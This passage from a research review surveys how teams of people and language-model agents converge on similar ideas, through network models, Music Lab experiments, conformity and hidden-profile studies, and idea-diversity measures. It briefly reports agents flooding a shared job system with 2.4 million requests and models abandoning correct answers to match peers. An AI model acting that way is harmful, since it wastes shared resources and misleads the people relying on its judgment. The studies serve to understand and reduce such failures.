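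Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but it does reverse if the simulated researchers behave differently. They describe a 2015 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each researcher has a fixed chance of trying the option that looks worse. The cycle did better when this chance was 5%, but the complete network did better when it was 35%. Researchers who explore anyway keep testing the neglected option, so sharing everything does little harm. Connected communities also did better in another model, where some members pushed a favored view regardless of the evidence.

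They conclude that cutting links is bad advice in general, because a community would have to know in advance how far apart the two methods are, which is what it is trying to find out. Collecting more data per round or adding researchers raises reliability without the long delay. If neither is possible, they would still have the agents share all their results, but change how the agents behave. In a recent review, Zollman (2025) also describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex".

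This is a strong objection to isolation as a default, but research agents may often work under the three conditions that favor sparse networks: a small group, little data per round and a small difference between the options. Nine agents training models on a limited budget can easily meet all three. If a program's score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of one point, and two directions differ by half a point, the worse direction will score higher 36% of the time when each is run once.

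### Rugged search landscapes

The simulated researchers in Zollman's model choose between two fixed methods, while AI research agents usually adjust a program with many parts. In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated this kind of search using an *NK landscape*, in which a solution is a string of *N* yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on *K* of the others. With *N* = 20, there are about a million possible solutions. More recent work on AI in science builds on their simulation.

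When *K* is zero, an agent can reach the best solution by improving one choice at a time, but when *K* is higher, it can get stuck. Suppose a training program scores 72 with no data filtering and a low learning rate (the size of each update to the model). Filtering alone lowers the score to 71, and a high learning rate alone lowers it to 70, but the two together raise it to 76. An agent that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 72. The starting program is a *local optimum*, a solution that no single change improves, and a landscape with many local optima is called rugged.

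Lazer and Friedman's agents explore by changing one choice at random. At regular intervals, they look at their neighbors' solutions and copy the best one if it scores higher than their own. Frequent copying raised the community's scores early on but lowered them in the long run, because agents converged on the same local optimum before exploring much of the landscape.

In the bandit models, agents converge on the wrong option because of misleading noise in their results. On a rugged landscape, they can converge too early even though every score is exact and copying a better solution improves their own. More careful measurement would therefore not solve the problem.

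The simulation probably overstates the danger for agents that can read one another's reasoning. Its agents copy only whole solutions, and only those that score higher. Under that rule, Park and colleagues' agents would have discarded the slow first version of the packing idea they later improved.

### Dividing labor among directions

A team can crowd into one direction even when nobody is mistaken. If all the agents know which direction is most likely to succeed and each chooses it, they all work on the same thing. Philosophers had worried about this well before the network simulations. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so every chemist uses them. In the story, only model building would have worked,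 so the chemists never find the structure.

Kitcher describes each method by its *return function*, the probability that it produces the answer if *n* people work on it. One version is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. He assumes that at most one method can work, so the two probabilities add. With *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

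*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

With nine chemists, *k* = 0.5, and methods with *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the formula assigns five chemists to the first method and four to the second. Together they have a 72% chance of success, compared with 49% if all nine use the first method. Five chemists already give the first method 92% of its maximum chance of success, so a sixth would add less there than on the second method.

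Nobody has to direct the chemists for this to happen. Kitcher supposes that they want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist then does best to choose the method with the highest chance of success per person using it, which can mean leaving a crowded method for an emptier one. In the example above, prize-seekers settle at six and three, with a 71% chance of success. They do almost as well as a planned community, and far better than chemists who use the method they think most likely to work.

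This fails when a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes progress. A chemist who moves alone to a method nobody is using gains nothing, so everyone can get stuck on the popular one. Kitcher notes that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens extends the argument to science's actual reward system. He explains the practice of crediting only the first discoverer as a way to spread researchers across programs so that society benefits as much as possible. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defense assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule discourages researchers from replicating them. Rewarding AI agents only for new results could likewise discourage the reruns that expose lucky high scores.

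Scientists competing for a prize also need to know how many others are working on each method. Kitcher's chemists divide up the work because they have this information, whereas Zollman's sparse networks preserve diversity by limiting whose results each scientist sees. A forum could in principle show agents which directions others are pursuing without showing how well each is going.

The benefit of spreading out can be larger when there are more directions. Suppose one direction has a 30% chance of working and eight others have a 15% chance each, all independent of one another. If nine agents all choose the favorite, the team succeeds at most 30% of the time. If one agent takes each direction, and one agent is enough to find whatever works there, the team fails only when all nine directions fail:

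1 − 0.7 × 0.85⁸ = 0.81.

The team succeeds 81% of the time, although eight of its nine agents work on ideas that look half as promising as the favorite.

The condition that one agent is enough matters a great deal. If a direction works but each agent in it has only some chance of finding out how, the comparison changes:

| Chance that one agent finds what works in a sound direction | Nine agents on the favorite | One agent on each direction |
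|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 54% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 18% | 14% |

In the 20% row, four agents on the favorite and one on each of five others would succeed 29% of the time, more often than at either extreme. The directions also have to be independent. If the eight alternatives all rest on one assumption, so that they work or fail together, nine agents who each succeed whenever their direction is sound reach only 40.5%, half the original figure.

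### When every researcher consults the same AI system

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) adds an AI system to Lazer and Friedman's kind of model to test whether a shared tool creates an epistemic monoculture, a community whose methods and topics have become too alike. In the model, 100 simulated researchers search a landscape with *N* = 20 and *K* = 5. In each round, a researcher has a 25% chance of turning to others for a solution, and otherwise explores by changing one choice.

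In the first study, researchers sometimes ask the AI instead of a neighbor. The shared AI picks one of the ten best solutions from the previous round and gives the researcher that solution's last four choices, which the researcher adopts only if they help. A personalized AI tries all 16 settings of those four choices and returns the one that best fits the researcher's existing solution.

When a quarter of these consultations went to the AI, the community with personalized advice did best. The community with the shared system did as well early on but then settled on a worse solution. Its researchers also became alike faster than those without AI, as measured by the average share of choices on which two researchers differed. When three-quarters of consultations went to the AI, the community with personalized advice also settled too early, and a mixed community in which only half of the researchers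 had access to personalized AI did best.

In a second study, simulated researchers asked the AI when they would otherwise have explored. The shared AI now gave everyone part of the single best solution, and this community did worst at every setting. Similarity is only part of the reason, because the researchers also explored less. In later rounds, the suggestions rarely fit the rest of a researcher's solution, so the researcher rejected them and lost the turn. At the high query rate, researchers explored in only about 19% of rounds, compared with 75% in a community without AI. The first study is better evidence about convergence, because asking the AI there replaced copying from neighbors and left exploration at 75%.

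The mixed community did well in the second study too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that members with AI make large early gains that spread to the rest, while those without it keep exploring after the AI has stopped helping. On a much more rugged landscape, with *K* = 10, it became an advantage to ask a personalized AI more often, so the best amount of AI use depends on the problem.

The shared AI in this model has no knowledge of its own and only passes on pieces of the community's best recent work. This makes it more like a forum that shows only the leading programs than a language model with ideas from its training. It is still a crude model of a forum, because the simulated researchers accept any piece that raises their score, regardless of why it works. Experiments can test whether people and language models copy more or less readily than this.

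## Experiments on social influence among people and language models

### A cascade in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the sequential cascade model into a game played for money. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two *b* balls and one *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six people took turns privately looking at one ball from the urn and announcing a guess about which urn it was. The experimenters put the ball back after each draw. Later players heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls drawn.

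Each player's ball indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time. If players go with their own ball when the evidence is tied, a third player who has heard two guesses of urn A should also guess A, even after seeing a *b*. People usually followed the earlier guesses when it was rational to do so, forming cascades in 41 of the 56 such rounds.

Under the same assumptions, the first two players both see the right ball four times as often as they both see the wrong one, so one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn. With only six players, the game was too short to show whether a wrong cascade would last.

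### The Music Lab markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied how 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, chose music. Unlike the urn experiments, this task had no right answer or known odds. Participants saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, listened to as many as they liked, rated them and could download them for free.

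A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Participants in each world saw only that world's download counts, which started at zero. If popularity depended only on the songs, all eight worlds should have ended up with roughly the same hits.

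Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran this design twice. The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second listed them in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, the worlds with visible counts had bigger hits than the independent group, and their hits varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

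The comparison between the two experiments is harder to interpret than the comparison within each, because they drew participants from different parts of the website and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. The ranked list also made popular songs easier to find, which would help those songs even if participants ignored the counts. The median participant listened to only one song, so being at the top of the list probably mattered a good deal.

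A later experiment tested whether false popularity could become self-fulfilling. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the most appealing songs eventually recovered, so people were not following the counts alone.

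### When people search for better solutions

Two other experiments are closer to research because participants received a score and could improve on one another's work. They led to opposite conclusions about how much of that work people should see.

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a map for the best place to drill for oil. Over 15 rounds, each person saw the locations and earnings of three others. Mason and Watts compared eight networks, some of which took more steps than others to spread a good location to the whole group. Groups did better in the faster networks, even though the map was supposed to favor slower ones, since fast spread could lead a group to settle on a minor peak before anyone found the main one.

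Mason and Watts's result contradicts the simulations by Lazer and Friedman, in which frequent copying led agents to settle too early. Mason and Watts attribute the difference to how people decide when to explore. Lazer and Friedman's agents followed a fixed rule, while people considered their neighbors' positions and how much they could still gain.

Derex and Boyd (2016) found the reverse in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. Groups of six people combined ingredients into remedies for a virus, and better remedies became ingredients for later ones. In fully connected groups, everyone could learn from the most successful member, and the remedies soon lost most of their variety. Partially connected groups kept more kinds of remedies and developed complex ones that no fully connected group produced.

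Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. On the oil map, a good location is useful to anyone who learns of it, and nobody needs the locations the group abandoned. The complex remedies required products from different lines of work, so a group that abandoned one line early lost an ingredient it would need later. A team of research agents might face either situation. The team loses little by quickly spreading the better of data filtering and self-training if each works alone, but if the best program needs both, the team has to keep self-training going while it still looks worse.

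### Music Lab with 168,480 language model agents

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design in October 2026 with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know from its training which were popular. They gave the agents the titles and lyrics but no audio, and assigned each agent an invented age, gender, country and taste in music.

Each agent acted once. It saw all 48 titles and chose four songs, then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

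For each model, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ranked by count, with counts |

There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Counts appeared at both steps, so a song's popularity could affect both whether an agent read its lyrics and what the agent thought of them.

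#### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Both main measures use a song's *market share*, its fraction of all recommendations in its world. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares in an influence world (*p*) with those in the independent world (*q*):

D = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …

The measure is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every count so that a song with no recommendations would not make the result infinite.

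*Unpredictability* is how much a song's market share differed between the eight influence worlds. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in share across all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the results over the 48 songs. The independent condition had only one large world, so they repeatedly split it in half and compared the halves.

An invented market with three songs shows the difference between the two:

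| Song | Independent share | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The two influence worlds are equally concentrated, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% in each. But World 1 exaggerates a preference the agents already had, while in World 2 their least favorite song became the most popular. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.09 in World 1 and 0.58 in World 2. The song shares differ between the worlds by 50, 10 and 60 percentage points, so the unpredictability, which is the average difference, is 40 points. If both worlds had had World 2's song shares, divergence would have been high and unpredictability would have been zero.

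#### What the models did

Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5. The eight models without a reasoning phase diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

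Two halves of the independent world produced nearly the same hits without counts, but every model's worlds diverged when counts were shown. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, while three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how much depended on the earliest choices. They correlated the market shares among the first 30 agents in a world with the shares among all the agents who came later, and compared this with how well the independent world predicted popularity. Under strong influence, the results included:

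| Population | Correlation with independent popularity | Correlation between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, later agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to create, and the songs themselves had little effect. For GPT-5, the two correlations are similar, so its high correlation for early agents is partly explained by some songs appealing to both early and later agents. GPT-5's popular songs also matched its independent preferences more closely than people's popular songs matched theirs.

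#### Correction over time

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether later choices undid early mistakes. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half agreed better with the independent ranking.

People corrected themselves in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might still have corrected themselves in longer sequences. A small change is more worrying in Gemma 3 4B than in GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed its own preferences more closely from the start and so had less room to improve.

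#### Capability, and the comparison with people

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every more capable model diverged less. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. There were only 13 models, and the reasoning models mostly had the higher scores, so the data can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning. All 13 are less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might herd even less.

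The figures of nine times and four times are rougher than the comparisons among models because the people and the agents worked under different conditions. People listened to music, while agents read lyrics. People also chose how many songs to try, and in the first Music Lab experiment they saw a grid instead of a list. People may also overlook a number on a web page more easily than a model overlooks one in its prompt. The researchers could read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and it mentioned song popularity in every log.

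The comparison under strong influence may be too favorable to the models. When the order was random, people strongly favored songs near the top of the list, but most models did not. Some of the human herding in the ranked market may therefore have come from people choosing whatever was at the top.

### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents a choice they could base only on other agents' opinions. Each agent held one of two meaningless labels, such as *k* and *z*, neither better than the other. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents, which the prompt called its friends, with their labels. It then picked a label for itself. Nobody told the agents to agree.

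Let *m* be the lead of one label as a fraction of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 hold *k* and 20 hold *z*, then *m* is 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing *k* followed an S-shaped curve:

P = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0, an agent ignores the others and picks at random. With the 30–20 split, an agent has a 60% chance of joining the majority at β = 1 and an 82% chance at β = 3.75, a value that matches how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agreed. Each agent that switches to the majority increases its lead, so if β is large enough, the whole group ends up choosing the same label.

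In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the majority force (β), which is the pull toward the majority's opinion, became weaker as the group grew. Larger groups also need a higher β to agree, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 1.15 for ten agents and 3.5 for a thousand. Groups of Llama 3 70B stopped agreeing reliably at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000.

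Most research teams in the studies so far have had fewer than 30 agents, a size at which both effects favor agreement. But the groups in these experiments were choosing between equally good labels, so following the majority did no harm and was a sensible way to coordinate.

This may also explain why more capable models followed the majority more in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues but less in the one by Hashemi and colleagues. The agents choosing songs in the latter experiment could also judge the lyrics, while the agents choosing labels in the former had only the majority to go on.

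Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on two follow-ups in which the models had some basis of their own for choosing. In one, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia gave models simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. The models were always right on their own, but began giving wrong answers when the prompt said that others had. They conformed more often when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". In the second follow-up, groups of 50 agents often settled for a long time on positions that their members would not have chosen alone. A few agents that kept to one position regardless of the others could move the group to that position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed them.

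In a 2026 study, agents played the "naming game", in which they try to settle on a shared name. The size at which a group's behavior changed depended on the model and on what the agents were deciding, according to City St George's, a university in London.

Making models more stubborn would not necessarily help. Hashemi and colleagues describe a study by Hussain and Nielbo (2026) that tested ways to reduce conformity in 23 models. Most methods that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions whose answers the models could work out, but the trade-off remained on two harder sets of questions, including one that tests recall of facts. This is a reason to give research agents ways to check claims, such as rerunning a teammate's code, so that they don't have to decide whether to accept a claim on trust.

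### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, so they can measure how one agent reacts to its peers before running a whole group. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for agents deciding whether to share a political post on a social network. They gave the agent the text of the post and told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post. They repeated the prompt 200 times for each combination of post, *m* and *k*, and recorded how often the agent answered yes.

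An agent can get several chances to share, because it decides again whenever more of its contacts have shared. If *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on are its chances of sharing at each new count, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

F = 1 − (1 − *f*(1))(1 − *f*(2)) … (1 − *f*(*m*)).

For example, if an agent's chances of following its peers at three successive moments are 10%, 20% and 30%, its chance of following them at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. An agent that is unlikely to follow its peers at any one moment may therefore still follow them eventually. The same could happen on a research forum where an agent keeps returning to see how many teammates have switched to filtering.

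Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a mathematical model of spreading on networks. The model closely predicted how far posts spread in full runs with 1,000 agents and how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large cascade, though one post, and to a lesser extent another, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The predictions required measuring agents' responses at each number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, but one with 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same fraction, shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini ignored this difference and used an average response, they often predicted that a cascade would start from far fewer sharers than it needed. The errors were largest on networks where a few agents had many contacts. Responses also depended on the post's wording.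 With one sharer among three contacts, agents shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

The study used one small model, Mistral 7B, and agents with no memory. The prompt also included an instruction to maximize engagement, which gave the agents a reason to like popular posts. A developer could run a similar test on research agents by varying how many teammates the forum shows working on each research direction. Predicting the course of a whole project would be much harder, because the agents would also react to scores, code and their own earlier experiments. Even in the study's simpler setup, measuring the response at up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.

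### Evidence that only one member holds

In all these experiments, agents could be influenced too much by what others chose. A group can also fail because one member has decisive evidence that the others never use. Psychologists test for this with a *hidden profile*, a decision where the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. It also found that groups given a hidden profile are less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have every fact.

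Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so West City looks attractive. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two agents each know a fact about the tunnel to East Town, and together those facts rule it out. North Hill is the right choice, but the agents can find this out only by volunteering what they know, and they aren't told that their information differs.

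People and GPT-4.1 agents both attempted three of the 65 tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 13% to 39%, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start. It raised the agents' accuracy from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% for agents who had all the facts from the start. Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew and tended to agree early based on the facts they all had.

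Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with newer models. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

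The jump to 85% suggests that the weakness is not permanent, although even the best group did worse than a single well-informed agent. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model did.

Agent B in the four-agent example was in a similar position when it did not post its self-training scores. B can share its results with everyone on a forum, but only if it realizes that nobody else has them. Posting may not be enough either. Anthropic notes that members of human groups sometimes mention a private fact but don't press it once the others agree. Similarly, one contrary result on a busy forum could get lost among many posts about the leading direction.

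### From songs to research

The experiment by Hashemi and colleagues is the largest direct test of herding among language models, but its agents chose songs, which limits what it can tell us about research. Songs have no correct rating, so agents that depart from their independent preferences may reduce variety, but they haven't made a mistake. A research agent can run an experiment and learn that a popular method does not work. The experiments by Mason and Watts and by Derex and Boyd are better guides here because they gave people scored tasks. They found that sharing can help or hurt, depending on how solutions combine.

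The song agents also saw only counts, much like the agents in the mathematical models of cascades. A research forum can show the evidence behind a choice, though this helps less if agents skim. Hashemi and colleagues had agents choose four titles before reading any lyrics, which is much like scanning an index of forum posts and opening a few. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, but the main patterns remained. A leaderboard is similar to the strong-influence condition because it puts the most successful entries at the top, where they get more attention. But a research score usually measures something about the work, while a song's count might reflect little more than early luck.

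Each song agent acted once and left, but research agents work for hours, which could make them converge either less or more. They have time to notice that a popular direction has stalled. However, their work also changes the options, whereas recommending a song did not improve it. If most of a team improves the filtering code, filtering becomes better developed than self-training, and an agent that compares the two fairly may then have good reason to join the majority.

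Each of Hashemi and colleagues' populations also used a single model. This limits what we can learn from the study about mixed teams, but it matches many research teams, including the nine copies of Claude that Wen and colleagues ran. Using a single model also made the agents alike before any of them saw a count. On a scale where 0 means that all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean that a few songs get almost all the choices, the independent worlds of the 13 models averaged 0.446, compared with 0.187 for people choosing independently. The models had different songs and a different task, so the gap is only suggestive, but the agents' recommendations were already concentrated on a few songs when the agents could not influence one another.

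## Similar ideas from agents that never communicate

Agents can converge before any of them reads a message. In the study by Hashemi and colleagues, agents that saw no counts still recommended much the same songs. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents, whose lists of ideas were skewed toward a few families.

### Ideas from the same starting papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared research ideas from AI agents with human-written papers in the same areas. The first version, from May 2026, used 37,802 ideas about AI and machine learning. The current version uses 219,655 ideas from 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology.

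To generate each idea, Tang and Yang gave an agent framework the titles and abstracts of five related papers. They used five frameworks, which are programs that lead a language model through a task in set steps. The simplest asked the model once for a novel idea. Others had the model criticize its own proposals, play a postdoc advising a student, or run a tournament between rival hypotheses. Tang and Yang ran four open models in every framework and GPT-5.4 on a smaller sample.

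To make the texts comparable, a language model reduced every AI idea and human paper to a research question and a method. Another program turned each result into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. An area's breadth is the average distance over all pairs of texts:

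Breadth = average of (1 − cosine similarity)

AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, and human papers 0.599. Ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from different models 0.570, so changing the framework or the model still left the ideas closer together than human papers. The AI ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, and in mathematics there was no significant difference.

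One set of input papers, about machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items), shows how this can happen. One of the papers introduced a method called Polynormer. Four of the five frameworks proposed something that used polynomials, and three gave their method a name beginning with "Poly".

Some of the narrowness therefore probably comes from the reading list. Human authors know far more of their field than five abstracts, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that knowledge from any difference in how people and models think. Four of the frameworks could search for more papers. Searching moved their ideas further from the starting five but did not close the gap with the human authors.

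The ideas also varied more in method than in purpose. Only 10.5% had a research question that was missing from the five papers, while 90.4% included a new method. The shortage of new questions is less of a problem for a team with an evaluator, since the team's question is usually fixed in advance.

### What embedding distance can and cannot show

Similarity scores are informative only when compared with others from the same set-up. In the first version of Tang and Yang's study, human papers in the same area had an average similarity of 0.77. In the current version, which uses the same embedding program but different papers and a different way of preparing the text, the average is about 0.40.

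Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example from a study of fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37 because they were phrased differently. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. When Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories by meaning, people's ideas were still more varied than the model's, but the standardized gap was a third to a half as large as with embeddings.

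Distance is an even weaker guide to scientific novelty. A garbled proposal could be far from every existing paper, while a small change that makes an algorithm work might barely move the proposal's embedding. Tang and Yang also used the citations of the 20 nearest human papers to estimate how influential an idea would be. When they checked this estimate on real papers, its rank correlation with the papers' own citations was only 0.155. Their study is decent evidence that agents' proposals cluster, but it can't show that the proposals are worse.

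### Likeness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied ordinary open-ended requests instead of research. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned identical mottos for a self-help page.

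Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between responses to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than this. They reanalyzed the original responses and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity, but it accounts for much of the headline figure.

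Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each response to one request, for a metaphor about time, compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the part of their data that Schaeffer and colleagues could check, 90.2% of responses compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The rest were spread over many rarer metaphors.

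A research team could start out in much the same way. If each of nine agents has a 90% chance of choosing the favorite direction, about eight will choose it before anyone posts. There is a 61% chance that at least one agent chooses something else. A forum that let that agent continue would preserve what little variety the team had.

People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and nobody knows whether they would do better on this request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

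### Shared defaults in working agents

The 18 agents that gave their code branch the same name had a forum, but it probably had little on it when they started, so a shared default is still the most likely explanation.

Anthropic found a clearer case in a writing workshop, where agents wrote short fiction and critiqued each other's work. Several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in the same run could have influenced each other, but the title appeared in several runs, and agents in different runs couldn't exchange messages.

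In a third experiment, agents on one team were each asked to build something impressive. More than half built either ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. These agents could communicate, yet the ones with similar projects ran into similar failures. Having a forum did not keep the agents from choosing similar projects, though it may still have influenced their choices.

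Some shared defaults do more harm than a repeated name or title. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help by letting agents agree on rules, so communication may sometimes reduce the harm caused by agents behaving alike.

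### When isolated agents carry out the research

The best evidence against strong common-cause similarity comes from agents that analyzed real data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times, with the same prompt and no memory of the other runs.

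The researchers compared every pair of statistical analyses on 174 choices, such as which countries and controls to include. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices both analyses make divided by the number that at least one makes. Lower similarity means more variety.

| Analyses compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Human with human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with Claude Code | about 0.45 |
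| Codex with Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
| Human with Claude Code | 0.38 |
| Human with Codex | 0.45 |

Claude Code's analyses were as varied as the human teams' by this measure, and it ran about three times as many. Codex matched the human teams in the number of analyses it ran, but its analyses were much more alike than theirs. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex also matched human diversity is therefore true only of the number of analyses.

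Both agents also varied less than the human teams on one important choice, whether to include Eastern European countries. A quarter of the sampled human teams included them, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Averaging over 174 choices can hide agreement on the most important one.

These results don't necessarily contradict Tang and Yang's. Proposing one idea gives an agent a single chance to depart from its default, while a full analysis involves many decisions and usually several versions. Agents on a research team do both, so they might choose the same direction and still differ a good deal in how they pursue it.

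### Why correlated errors limit the value of more agents

Suppose *n* agents each estimate how much a classifier improves with data filtering, and the team averages their estimates. Each estimate's error has variance *s*² (the average squared error, if errors average to zero), and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*.

One way to picture this is to split each error into two parts. A shared part, with variance *rs*², might come from a quirk of the test data or a mistaken assumption that every copy of the model makes. The other part, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*², is the agent's own. Averaging shrinks the second part by a factor of *n* but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average is

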